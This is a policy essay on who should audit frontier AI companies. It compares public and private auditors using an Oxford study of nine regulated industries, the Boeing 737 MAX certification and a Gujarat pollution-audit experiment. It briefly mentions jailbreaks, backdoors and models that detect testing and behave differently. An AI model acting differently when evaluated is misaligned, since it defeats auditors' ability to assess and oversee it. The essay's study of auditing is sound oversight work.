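# Who should audit advanced AI: public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society compared

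## What an AI audit involves and who can carry it out

In an audit of an AI company, someone outside the company checks its models, security or management against a claim, a rule or a standard. The debate is mostly about developers of frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. These developers test their own models in-house, and governments and the companies now largely accept that outsiders should check that work. In September 2026 executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. There is little agreement beyond this. The outsider could be a government agency, a consultancy that the company hires, a university group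 or a campaigning non-profit, and these differ a good deal in what they can see and whom they can risk offending.

The case for outside auditors holds even though a company usually knows its own systems best and has its documents to hand. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, treats self-assessment as the usual starting point for an independent assessment but calls it unlikely to be enough, since people may judge their own work more leniently than outsiders would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that managers who want to launch a model have reason to push a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early.

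An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, which gives an auditor one kind of evidence. The auditor may also read internal records, interview staff and inspect buildings before deciding whether a company's claim is justified.

### What there is to audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides AI audits into governance, security and model audits. The paper, led by the University of Oxford, compares audits in nine regulated industries.

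A governance audit examines how a company makes decisions. For example, if company policy requires a senior person outside the development team to approve every release, the auditor would read the policy, ask for the approval record of the latest model and interview the people involved to learn whether the approver could have refused in practice.

A security audit checks how well a company keeps intruders out. The obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. So an auditor might check who can reach the servers that hold them, and then try to break in.

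A model audit looks at the AI itself, for example at whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

A good audit result in one area can give a misleading picture of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe a company with a well-defended public product and comparatively exposed training servers, where an audit of the product would miss the larger danger. They also point out that a developer rarely has just one model. It has test versions, customer versions and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale, and an auditor who examines only the flagship may be examining the model that behaves best. They therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole. When they surveyed current practice in December 2025, outside assessments dealt mostly with models and seldom with how the company ran itself.

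### The three steps of an audit

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three steps: developing the methods and criteria, collecting the evidence, and judging what the evidence shows. The cyberattack question illustrates each step.

Developing the audit starts with deciding what "help" means. It could mean explaining a well-known software flaw to a student or, much more worryingly, writing working code to exploit a flaw that nobody has yet patched. The auditor has to choose which kind to test, whether the imagined attacker is a novice or a professional, what tools the model gets, and how many successes would be cause for alarm. If the tasks are too easy, almost any model looks dangerous, and if the model gets no tools, a dangerous one may look harmless. Keeping the tests secret also matters. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*,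 warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

To collect the evidence, auditors run the model on the tasks repeatedly, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This is largely engineering work, since someone must prepare the tasks, connect the model to its tools and record what happened. The auditor also has to know which version of the model is being tested. The public version may refuse to attack anything, which is some evidence about its safeguards but little evidence about its abilities.

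The auditor then judges the results. If the model completes three tasks out of twenty, the auditor considers whether it failed the other seventeen because it could not do them or because it refused, whether an attacker with better tools would have got it to complete twelve, and whether the tasks resemble a real company's network. The auditor may ask for more tests, and compares the result with the threshold.

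An audit's finding can be very narrow. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for their lightest grade of audit, in which auditors with three weeks and ordinary remote access found no evidence that a system reliably assists with novel cyberattacks. Each of those qualifications limits the conclusion, and a fourth week might have produced such evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

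Different organisations can carry out the three steps. A government agency could write the cyberattack tasks and set the threshold, have a private firm run the tasks, and then judge the results itself. So the answer to "who should audit?" may differ from step to step.

### How much the auditor can see

The strength of a finding depends heavily on access. Casper and colleagues borrow three terms from software testing: black-box, grey-box and white-box.

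An auditor with black-box access enters prompts and reads the model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. If the model writes a working attack, the auditor has shown that it can. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and is easy to repeat. The two papers don't really conflict, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

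Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the model's internals. These might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which allows a steadier estimate of how often it would succeed than counting successes and failures. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also put fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, on the auditor's own data in this category. An auditor could train the model on hacking exercises and measure how much it improves, to get a more reliable upper limit on what a determined attacker could make it do. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, so the label "grey-box" on an audit report is of little use without a list of what the auditors could do.

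White-box access covers everything inside the model: the weights, the activations (the values that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the result). Instead of guessing at prompts, the auditor can use software that follows the gradients to search for an input that defeats the safeguards. The auditor can also alter the activations directly to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods exposed dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed. A white-box audit that finds no dangerous capabilities is therefore stronger evidence than a question-and-answer test with the same result, though it still doesn't prove that none exist.

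Access to a model's weights does little to help an auditor assess governance, because the weights do not record who approved a release. An auditor assessing governance needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

Companies are reasonably wary of giving auditors more than black-box access, because even grey-box access can let an outsider work out details of a model's design, and deeper access might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Companies can partly address this by letting auditors run whatever procedures they like on the company's own servers without being able to copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access.

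Time is also a form of access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. NPR reported that in 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, received four business days with OpenAI's Astra model after agreeing to five. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can often find only the obvious problems in periods that short.

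### The kinds of auditor

A public body is a government agency or institute that audits with its own staff. The company it audits does not choose or pay it, the law can give it a right of entry, and its staff can hold the clearances needed to see material on subjects such as weapons. Stein and colleagues list the risks of this approach, including political interference, corruption and inspectors who hope for a job at the firms they inspect.

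A publicly appointed auditor is a private firm, university, non-profit or individual expert whom a public body chooses. This brings in private expertise without letting the audited company choose its own auditor. Conflicts of interest can remain, because the appointed firm may sell the same company other services.

Academics and civil society organisations can also audit without being appointed. They are then free to choose what to audit and to publish the results, but they have no right to see anything the company keeps private and often have to work with the publicly available product. Stein and colleagues, who focus on audits required by law, suggest that the publicly appointed group could expand to include them, which obscures this practical difference between appointed and unappointed auditors.

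A company-selected auditor is an outsider chosen by the company under audit (the auditee), whether or not the company pays them. This group includes consultancies that the company hires. It also includes embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to that of its employees, if the company chose them. It excludes the company's internal audit department, which is part of the company.

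These kinds of auditor are defined by the arrangement they work under, so an organisation can move from one to another. The arrangement affects how free an auditor is to report bad news, even when its competence stays the same. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is a company-selected auditor when a developer invites it to examine an unreleased model, even if it is unpaid. If a regulator appointed METR to run the same tests with the same staff, METR would be a publicly appointed auditor, and the developer could not drop it after an unwelcome report. If METR tested a released model uninvited, it would be acting as a civil society organisation.

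### Independence, efficiency and flexibility

Independence is freedom from the auditee's influence. It is easier to assess as five questions than as one:

1. Who selects the auditor? A company that chooses can choose someone lenient, and an auditor who wants to be chosen again knows it.
2. Who pays? METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. It has also disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them, so the absence of a fee does not settle the matter.
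3. Who grants access, and who can withdraw it? Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".
4. Who clears the report for publication? Removing a trade secret or a recipe for an attack is defensible. Softening a conclusion is not, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information.
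5. What ties do the staff and their employer have? These include past and future jobs, shares, friendships and other contracts.

The last question rarely has a clear answer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against all ties would therefore exclude many of the people able to do the work. An auditor can also do well on some questions and badly on others. For example, a public body that needs a company's permission to enter does well on selection and payment but badly on access.

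Efficiency is the staff, money and time an auditor needs to reach a sound finding, so an audit that misses a danger is not efficient even if it costs little. The resources needed vary greatly with the task. Stein and colleagues asked AI auditing specialists what auditing one model would require within one to three years if the stakes proved high. The eleven who replied estimated that running standard benchmarks would take one to three full-time people a week, while testing by experts who actively try to draw out dangerous abilities would take 10 to 100 people a month. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest grade of audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the next grade $1 million or more, but they stress that these figures are very uncertain.

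Flexibility is how quickly an auditor can add capacity or change what it tests. A new model may have an ability that last year's tests do not cover. Stein and colleagues assume that a private market can add auditors faster than a government can hire them, and that public appointment also causes delays because it requires a tender.

Stein and colleagues suggest that the most independent auditors (public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society) may be less efficient and less flexible than private ones. They also suggest that independence matters most in the parts of an audit on which public safety depends. If both points hold, independent auditors should focus their limited capacity on those parts, and private auditors can take on more of the rest.

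The first point is empirical and could be wrong. A public body with money and good pay might hire quickly, and a private auditor's agility matters less if the company allows it only four days. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors under public oversight, doubt that most governments can keep enough specialists or match the pace of the industry. They also do not want any single institution, including the state, to hold too much power over the oversight of AI. A fast and expert public auditor would answer their doubts about capacity but not their objection to concentrated power.

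## The Oxford comparison of nine regulated industries

Stein and colleagues compared industries that are already routinely audited to find out which audits most need independent auditors. They worked out who does what in each industry and asked which features of an industry go along with a large state role. Their recommendations for AI draw on this comparison, as does their estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public auditors.

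### The nine regimes

Eight of the regimes are American and one is European. The researchers began with critical infrastructure sectors, kept those with especially fast innovation as measured by patents, and chose a typical product or security system from each.

The table lists the regimes from most to least public involvement. The overall score averages ratings on up to seven factors, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Criticality averages four of those factors: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, cost of verification and sensitivity of the information. The overall scores are as published, and the criticality averages are calculated from the published ratings.

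| Regime | What auditors check | Overall score | Criticality | Steps in which the regulator takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | Plants' digital systems | 2.66 | 2.5 | All three |
| Aviation | Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | 2.5 | All three |
| Life sciences | Medical software | 2.29 | 2.25 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Duties under the Digital Services Act | 2.0 | 1.75 | All three |
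| Defence contractors | Cybersecurity | 1.86 | 1.75 | Two |
| Power grid | Cybersecurity | 1.86 | 2.0 | Developing only |
| Telecommunications | Radio-frequency devices | 1.43 | 1.75 | Developing only |
| Accounting | Public companies' annual reports | 1.43 | 1.5 | Developing only |
| Finance | Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 1.5 | Developing only |
| *Advanced AI, 2024* | *Governance, security, models* | *1.7–2.86* | *1.5–3.0* | *Few audits so far* |

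The four regimes with the highest overall scores all have a regulator that takes part in every step. In the three with the lowest scores, the regulator helps to write the rules and leaves most of the rest to others. For radio devices, for example, private organisations collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks on those organisations. There are too many devices, of too many kinds, for officials to test each one, and the possible harm is fairly low.

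### Scoring nuclear cybersecurity

Stein and colleagues gave each factor a proxy that they could look up, because nobody can look up "uncertainty about the risk" itself. Nuclear cybersecurity, which scored highest, illustrates the method.

| Factor | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood in the UK's National Risk Register | Catastrophic | 3 |
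| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international (ISO) standards and share still in development | Over 2,000 pages, under half in development | 2 |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Inspections and simulations | 2 |
| Sensitivity of information | Government classification | Restricted | 3 |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | 1,500 | 3 |
| Specialised skill | Typical salary | $122,000 | 2 |
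| Public attention | Google News results, 2019–2024 | 43 million | 3 |

The ratings add up to 18, an average of 2.57. The published average is 2.66 because the summary of the scores omits one of the seven ratings, a medium. Nuclear cybersecurity ranks first with either average.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The researchers count any score above 1,000 as high. For AI, they assumed six firms, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each, which gives 1,875. They used salary as a proxy for specialised skill, on the theory that employers pay more for rare skills. For verification, they wanted the average price of an audit in each industry but couldn't get it, so they used how far the tests intrude on the auditee, from a logical check on paper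 to an experiment on the product in real use.

The last three factors in the table, which are not part of criticality, have more to do with who can carry out an audit than with how much it matters. A concentrated market has few companies to audit, so even a public agency that grows slowly can keep up. Public attention helps that agency get funding and powers. The need for specialised skills limits the choice of auditors, whoever appoints them.

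### What each kind of auditor can offer

The factors describe what an industry needs from its auditors. In an appendix, Stein and colleagues set out what four types of auditor can supply.

| | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High, under public scrutiny | Slow to grow | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Legal powers and security clearances |
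| Publicly appointed auditor | Potentially high, since good work wins reappointment | Slowed by tendering | Specialist | Depends on clearance |
| Company-selected auditor | At risk, since leniency wins repeat business | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on clearance |
| Internal auditor | Compromised by the company's interests | Ready to hand | Knows the product | Inside access |

These are ideal types drawn from the literature on auditing. The researchers stress that real auditors can improve on them or fall short, as many publicly appointed auditors currently fall short on independence.

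A public body's competence depends partly on politics. Agencies have historically built the expertise they needed even while competing with private employers, but they may have trouble finding people skilled in new, highly technical methods. If the public does not see a risk as important, the agency's mandate may also be weaker.

Internal auditors start with the most knowledge and access, though gatekeepers inside the company can restrict what they see. Reporting to the board instead of to management would make them somewhat more independent. They may still need outsiders to tell them how a model affects elections or people's health.

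For company-selected auditors, the appendix mentions accreditation, which regulators in the life sciences use to show who is competent to do what. Accreditation helps with competence much more than with independence, since a company could still pick the most lenient accredited firm.

### Three steps to a suitable auditor

A regulator following the logic of Stein and colleagues first asks how critical an audit is. It then asks who has, or could build up, the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. Finally, it asks which type of auditor suits both answers.

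Nuclear cybersecurity is highly critical, so independence matters most and a company-selected auditor is unsuitable. Efficiency is less of a concern because the market is concentrated, and public concern makes it easier to build an agency. These conditions favor a public body, which is roughly what the US has. Public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. All the types of auditor help develop the methods.

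Radio devices, by contrast, are better suited to private auditors. The harm is limited and the number of devices enormous, so the auditors' speed and capacity outweigh a small loss of independence.

The order of the questions matters because a company-selected auditor may be the wrong choice for a critical audit even if it is cheap and expert. The researchers would allow one only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard.

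An industry can reach that point over time. Stein and colleagues report that public bodies in aviation, medical devices and several kinds of cybersecurity learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private auditors. If AI follows the same path, heavy public involvement might be right for the next few years but unnecessary later.

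### The recommendation for AI

By this logic, different AI audits call for different auditors. Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or experts they appoint, to test models directly when the tests concern critical risks such as threats to national security, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Tests that try to draw out a model's knowledge of biological weapons would qualify. These tests have no settled method and require rare expertise, and a report of what worked could help an attacker. The results might also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

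The Oxford comparison recommends leaving governance audits, most security audits and benchmarks to private auditors under public oversight. Governance and security audits resemble work that auditors already do in other industries. Some security audits are exceptions because their findings could harm the public if leaked. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually need only black-box access and run largely automatically. A public body would accredit the private auditors, set quality standards for them and impose consequences when they fail.

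Public bodies would therefore have fewer but harder audits to do. The plan relies on the number of frontier developers staying small. If the number of companies or models surged, public bodies would need more staff or more help from private auditors. The researchers suggest a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with framework agreements in place so that a public body can appoint them quickly.

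They also want public bodies to have access to what private auditors learn. People with the most inside knowledge of a company do not always share it, and the researchers cite oil companies' climate research and the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, would give private auditors more of the work.

### How many public staff

Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of public auditors is for a jurisdiction like the US and depends on AI's criticality and market concentration staying high. They divided the number of auditing staff at existing regulators by the revenue of the industry each one oversees, then multiplied the result by the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

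Medical devices have 6.54 public auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue, and aviation has 28.92. At $25 billion of revenue, those ratios would give AI about 164 and 723 staff. At $100 billion, they would give 654 and 2,892, so the aviation ratio would put the total in the thousands rather than the hundreds.

The estimate rises in proportion to the companies' revenue, regardless of how much there is to audit. If the same six companies sold four times as much access to the same models, it would quadruple, though auditors would have no more models to test. More revenue may well mean more users and therefore more possible harm, which would justify more thorough audits. But there is no reason to expect the work to grow in exact proportion to revenue, and the researchers say that industry size and demand for audits need not rise and fall together.

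The choice of comparison industry matters even more. For a $25 billion market, the finance ratio gives about five staff and the nuclear cybersecurity ratio gives 1,667. The nuclear ratio is also doubtful. The appendix lists 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion, which is 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 66.67 printed there. The $0.36 billion is also an estimate of what plants spend on cybersecurity, which is much less than the industry earns from electricity, so the ratio is far higher than one based on revenue would be.

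The staff counts are rough too. For part of the aviation figure, the researchers divided the 1,354 people in the US aviation regulator's certification service equally among six tasks and counted two of those tasks as auditing.

It would make more sense to estimate staff numbers from the audits. The specialists whom Stein and colleagues consulted estimated that each of four kinds of test would occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: expert testing, tests of the model with extra tools, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its effects on society. Together, the tests for one high-stakes model would occupy 40 to 400 people for a month. A public body that had to audit one such model every month, and did all the tests itself, would need that many people all year round, plus others to judge the results. Hundreds of staff is a reasonable guess on this basis, but the range is far too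 wide for a budget.

### What the scores leave open

Stein and colleagues say that they did not measure whether audits worked in any of the nine industries. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's needs, an idea they take from the economist Claude Ménard's work on hybrid organisations. Their comparison can show that governments tend to audit critical industries themselves, but not that governments are right to do so. The researchers accept that politics and history also shaped these regimes.

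Some of the ratings are hard to defend. The researchers rated the possible harm from medical software high and from online platforms low, although the risk register entries they used for the two have the same "limited" impact and the same likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent. The entry for medical software was accidents involving dangerous goods, and the one for online platforms was public disorder. With a low harm rating, medical software's criticality would drop from 2.25 to 1.75, the same as that of radio devices, which have nearly the opposite kind of regime.

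The appendix also rates the market for defence contractors' cybersecurity as highly concentrated, although the only index value it gives is low, at 176. The news searches returned 43 million results for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and 50,000 for cybersecurity in the power grid, but the public is unlikely to care 860 times as much about nuclear plants. The researchers concede that their cut-offs between high, medium and low are somewhat arbitrary. With only nine industries in the sample, changing a few ratings could noticeably change the pattern.

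The scores for AI span such wide ranges that they support few conclusions. Its overall score ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers six of the nine industries, from defence contractors to nuclear plants. Its criticality score ranges from 1.5 to 3.0, which covers all nine, so AI could be about as critical as accounting or more critical than any industry in the sample.

This comes partly from uncertainty about the technology and partly from the proxies. The 2023 risk register had no entry for advanced AI, and information about AI models could get a low sensitivity rating because few rules yet restricted its sharing. So a new technology can look non-critical simply because governments have not yet classified it.

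The recommendation therefore depends less on the scores than on the researchers' judgement about each type of audit. That judgement seems sound, since a white-box search for weapons-related abilities is more sensitive than a multiple-choice test, but the researchers could have reached it without looking at nine other industries.

The comparison does not list academics and civil society separately and contains almost no information about them. In a footnote, Stein and colleagues say that counting them as appointed auditors would produce similar results. They give no scores to support this, and for every industry their chart of who audits what omits one-off audits by civil society groups.

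The claim is plausible for a university laboratory that a regulator appoints. A laboratory that works uninvited needs no tender and has no right of access, so its ratings for resources and access would both differ.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The coding of the nine regimes raises a further problem, which is clearest in aviation. Stein and colleagues rank it second for public involvement, with public bodies heavily involved in all three steps. The public body is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it in the US. But the law allows the FAA to delegate certification work, including to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. In the study's terms they were internal auditors, except that they acted on the regulator's behalf.

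In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators found that MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, contributed to both accidents.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. In 2018 four US aircraft makers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

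The FAA delegated work because its own staff were limited and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any official. It intended to hand over familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety.

However, Boeing could still influence the delegates it employed. In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39 per cent of them reported undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some delegates raised safety concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to the trade publication World of Aviation.

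The failures went beyond delegation. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models. This undermines the idea that a regulator can keep only the critical work, because it has to understand a system well enough to recognise that it is critical. A public body that left AI companies to sort the routine tests from the dangerous ones would have the same difficulty.

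Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing also improperly influenced simulator tests that the FAA ran itself. The tests measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, and the FAA ran them after the crashes, when it was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

US airlines suffered one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA relied on delegates throughout, so the 737 MAX case does not by itself show that delegation makes flying dangerous. It is stronger evidence about the study's coding. Stein and colleagues seem to have recorded who is formally responsible, and on that basis they were right, because the FAA issues the certificate and answers for it. But the auditee's own employees did most of the tasks on the 737 MAX. If the ranking reflected who does the work, aviation would probably fall well below second place, despite a criticality score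 as high as nuclear cybersecurity's, which would weaken the link between criticality and public auditing.

The staffing estimate has the same gap, because the FAA's 1,822 auditing staff do not include the manufacturers' delegates. A 723-person public body for AI that followed the FAA's model would therefore also rely on AI companies' employees to check their own employers' work.

Stein and colleagues suggest something close to this for the most critical model tests, a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the AI developer. The developer's people would know things about the model that nobody else does. After the 737 MAX, there is a good case for letting them help collect the evidence but not judge it.

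## Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were assigned and paid centrally

Stein and colleagues assumed that auditors may be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this by having pollution auditors assigned and paid centrally at about half of the industrial plants in the study. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors at those plants were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. This is strong evidence for publicly appointed auditors, although smoke and waste water are much easier to measure than the risks of an AI model.

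### The ordinary system

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, is responsible for about 20,000 plants and could not inspect them all. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the High Court required yearly outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policy, helped pay for the experiment.

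In the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took pollution readings, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certificate for a false report.

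Nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants disclosed paying about $480 on average. Proper measurements cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator did not trust the reports and reviewed them only cursorily.

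### The experiment

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to use that auditor.
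2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

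Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

At plants that hired their own auditors, 29 per cent of readings were false reports of compliance. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit and the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level, but the rechecks found only 19 per cent in that range.

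The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 5 per cent of readings. Auditors still misreported some particle readings, placing 39 per cent of plants just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to than at the plants that had hired them. The new rules are therefore unlikely to have worked only by attracting more honest firms.

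About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28 per cent reduction in air and water pollutants. But the original study found a clear reduction only in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance.

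The average reduction in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had kept their own auditors. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants cut pollution most. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold received a closure warning or had their power cut more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent of the time for plants less than 50 per cent over the limit. More honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where a plant had reason to fear a penalty from the regulator.

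Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring, the auditors' work and the plants' new pollution-control equipment, and benefits of $7,300 per plant. They call these figures far from definitive because the value of cleaner air and water is uncertain and the costs exclude running the equipment. The average audit fee nearly doubled.

### How much the appointment contributed

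The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of random assignment alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business even with rechecks. And an assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the measurements.

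Some evidence suggests that the checks and bonuses also contributed, so it would be a mistake to credit appointment with the whole 80 per cent. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. There are also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients.

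A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating it. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who review Italian municipalities' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect as sitting auditors' terms ended between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that had already switched with those still waiting.

The draw cut the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited from 31 per cent to under 1 per cent, and reappointments from 57 per cent to 1 per cent. Municipalities' net budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly because they collected more property tax.

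The effects were larger where the old auditor had been a local resident or was in a first term and could hope for a second. This fits the idea that auditors had been lenient because mayors chose them. However, Vannutelli measured the state of the budgets, which is only indirect evidence of how honest the audits were. The law also set minimum experience requirements for auditors in larger municipalities, so even this reform changed more than who chose the auditor.

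Both governments had trouble keeping or completing the reforms. In 2019, large Italian municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees. In Gujarat, the regulator approved the new system in 2012 but did not get the court's consent until 2015. The regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

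But 3ie reports that, as of 2019, the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks and its officials only scrutinised the auditors' reports. The statewide system therefore lacks a part that the researchers considered essential, and there is no good reason to assume that it also cuts false reports by 80 per cent. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

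### When the supplier pays

Who pays the auditor also seems to matter in inspections of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, blocked fire exits or broke other rules. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 rather than 6.5).

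The gap is a correlation, because nobody assigned payment at random. Short and colleagues did control for lasting differences between factories, so the gap does not simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. Brands usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record. The study was mainly about the auditors' experience, training and gender, and included who paid as a control variable.

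The effect looks much smaller than the one in Gujarat, although a count of violations is not directly comparable with a rate of false reports. This is possibly because factories that paid for their audits usually had less control over them than plants in Gujarat did, since the brand required the audit. If so, the power to choose the auditor may matter more than who pays, but these studies are not enough to establish that.

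The fee seems to be only one of several influences on auditors. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4 per cent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. They also cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services. Duflo and colleagues cite similar concerns about credit-rating agencies. An AI company's auditor could face the same temptations even if a common pool paid for the audit.

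### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Gujarat experiment shows that a government can get much more honest reports from private auditors without employing them itself. But the auditors were assigned by lottery, so the experiment is weaker evidence for letting a public body choose its auditors. Officials might favour a firm that is easy to work with or avoid one that embarrasses them.

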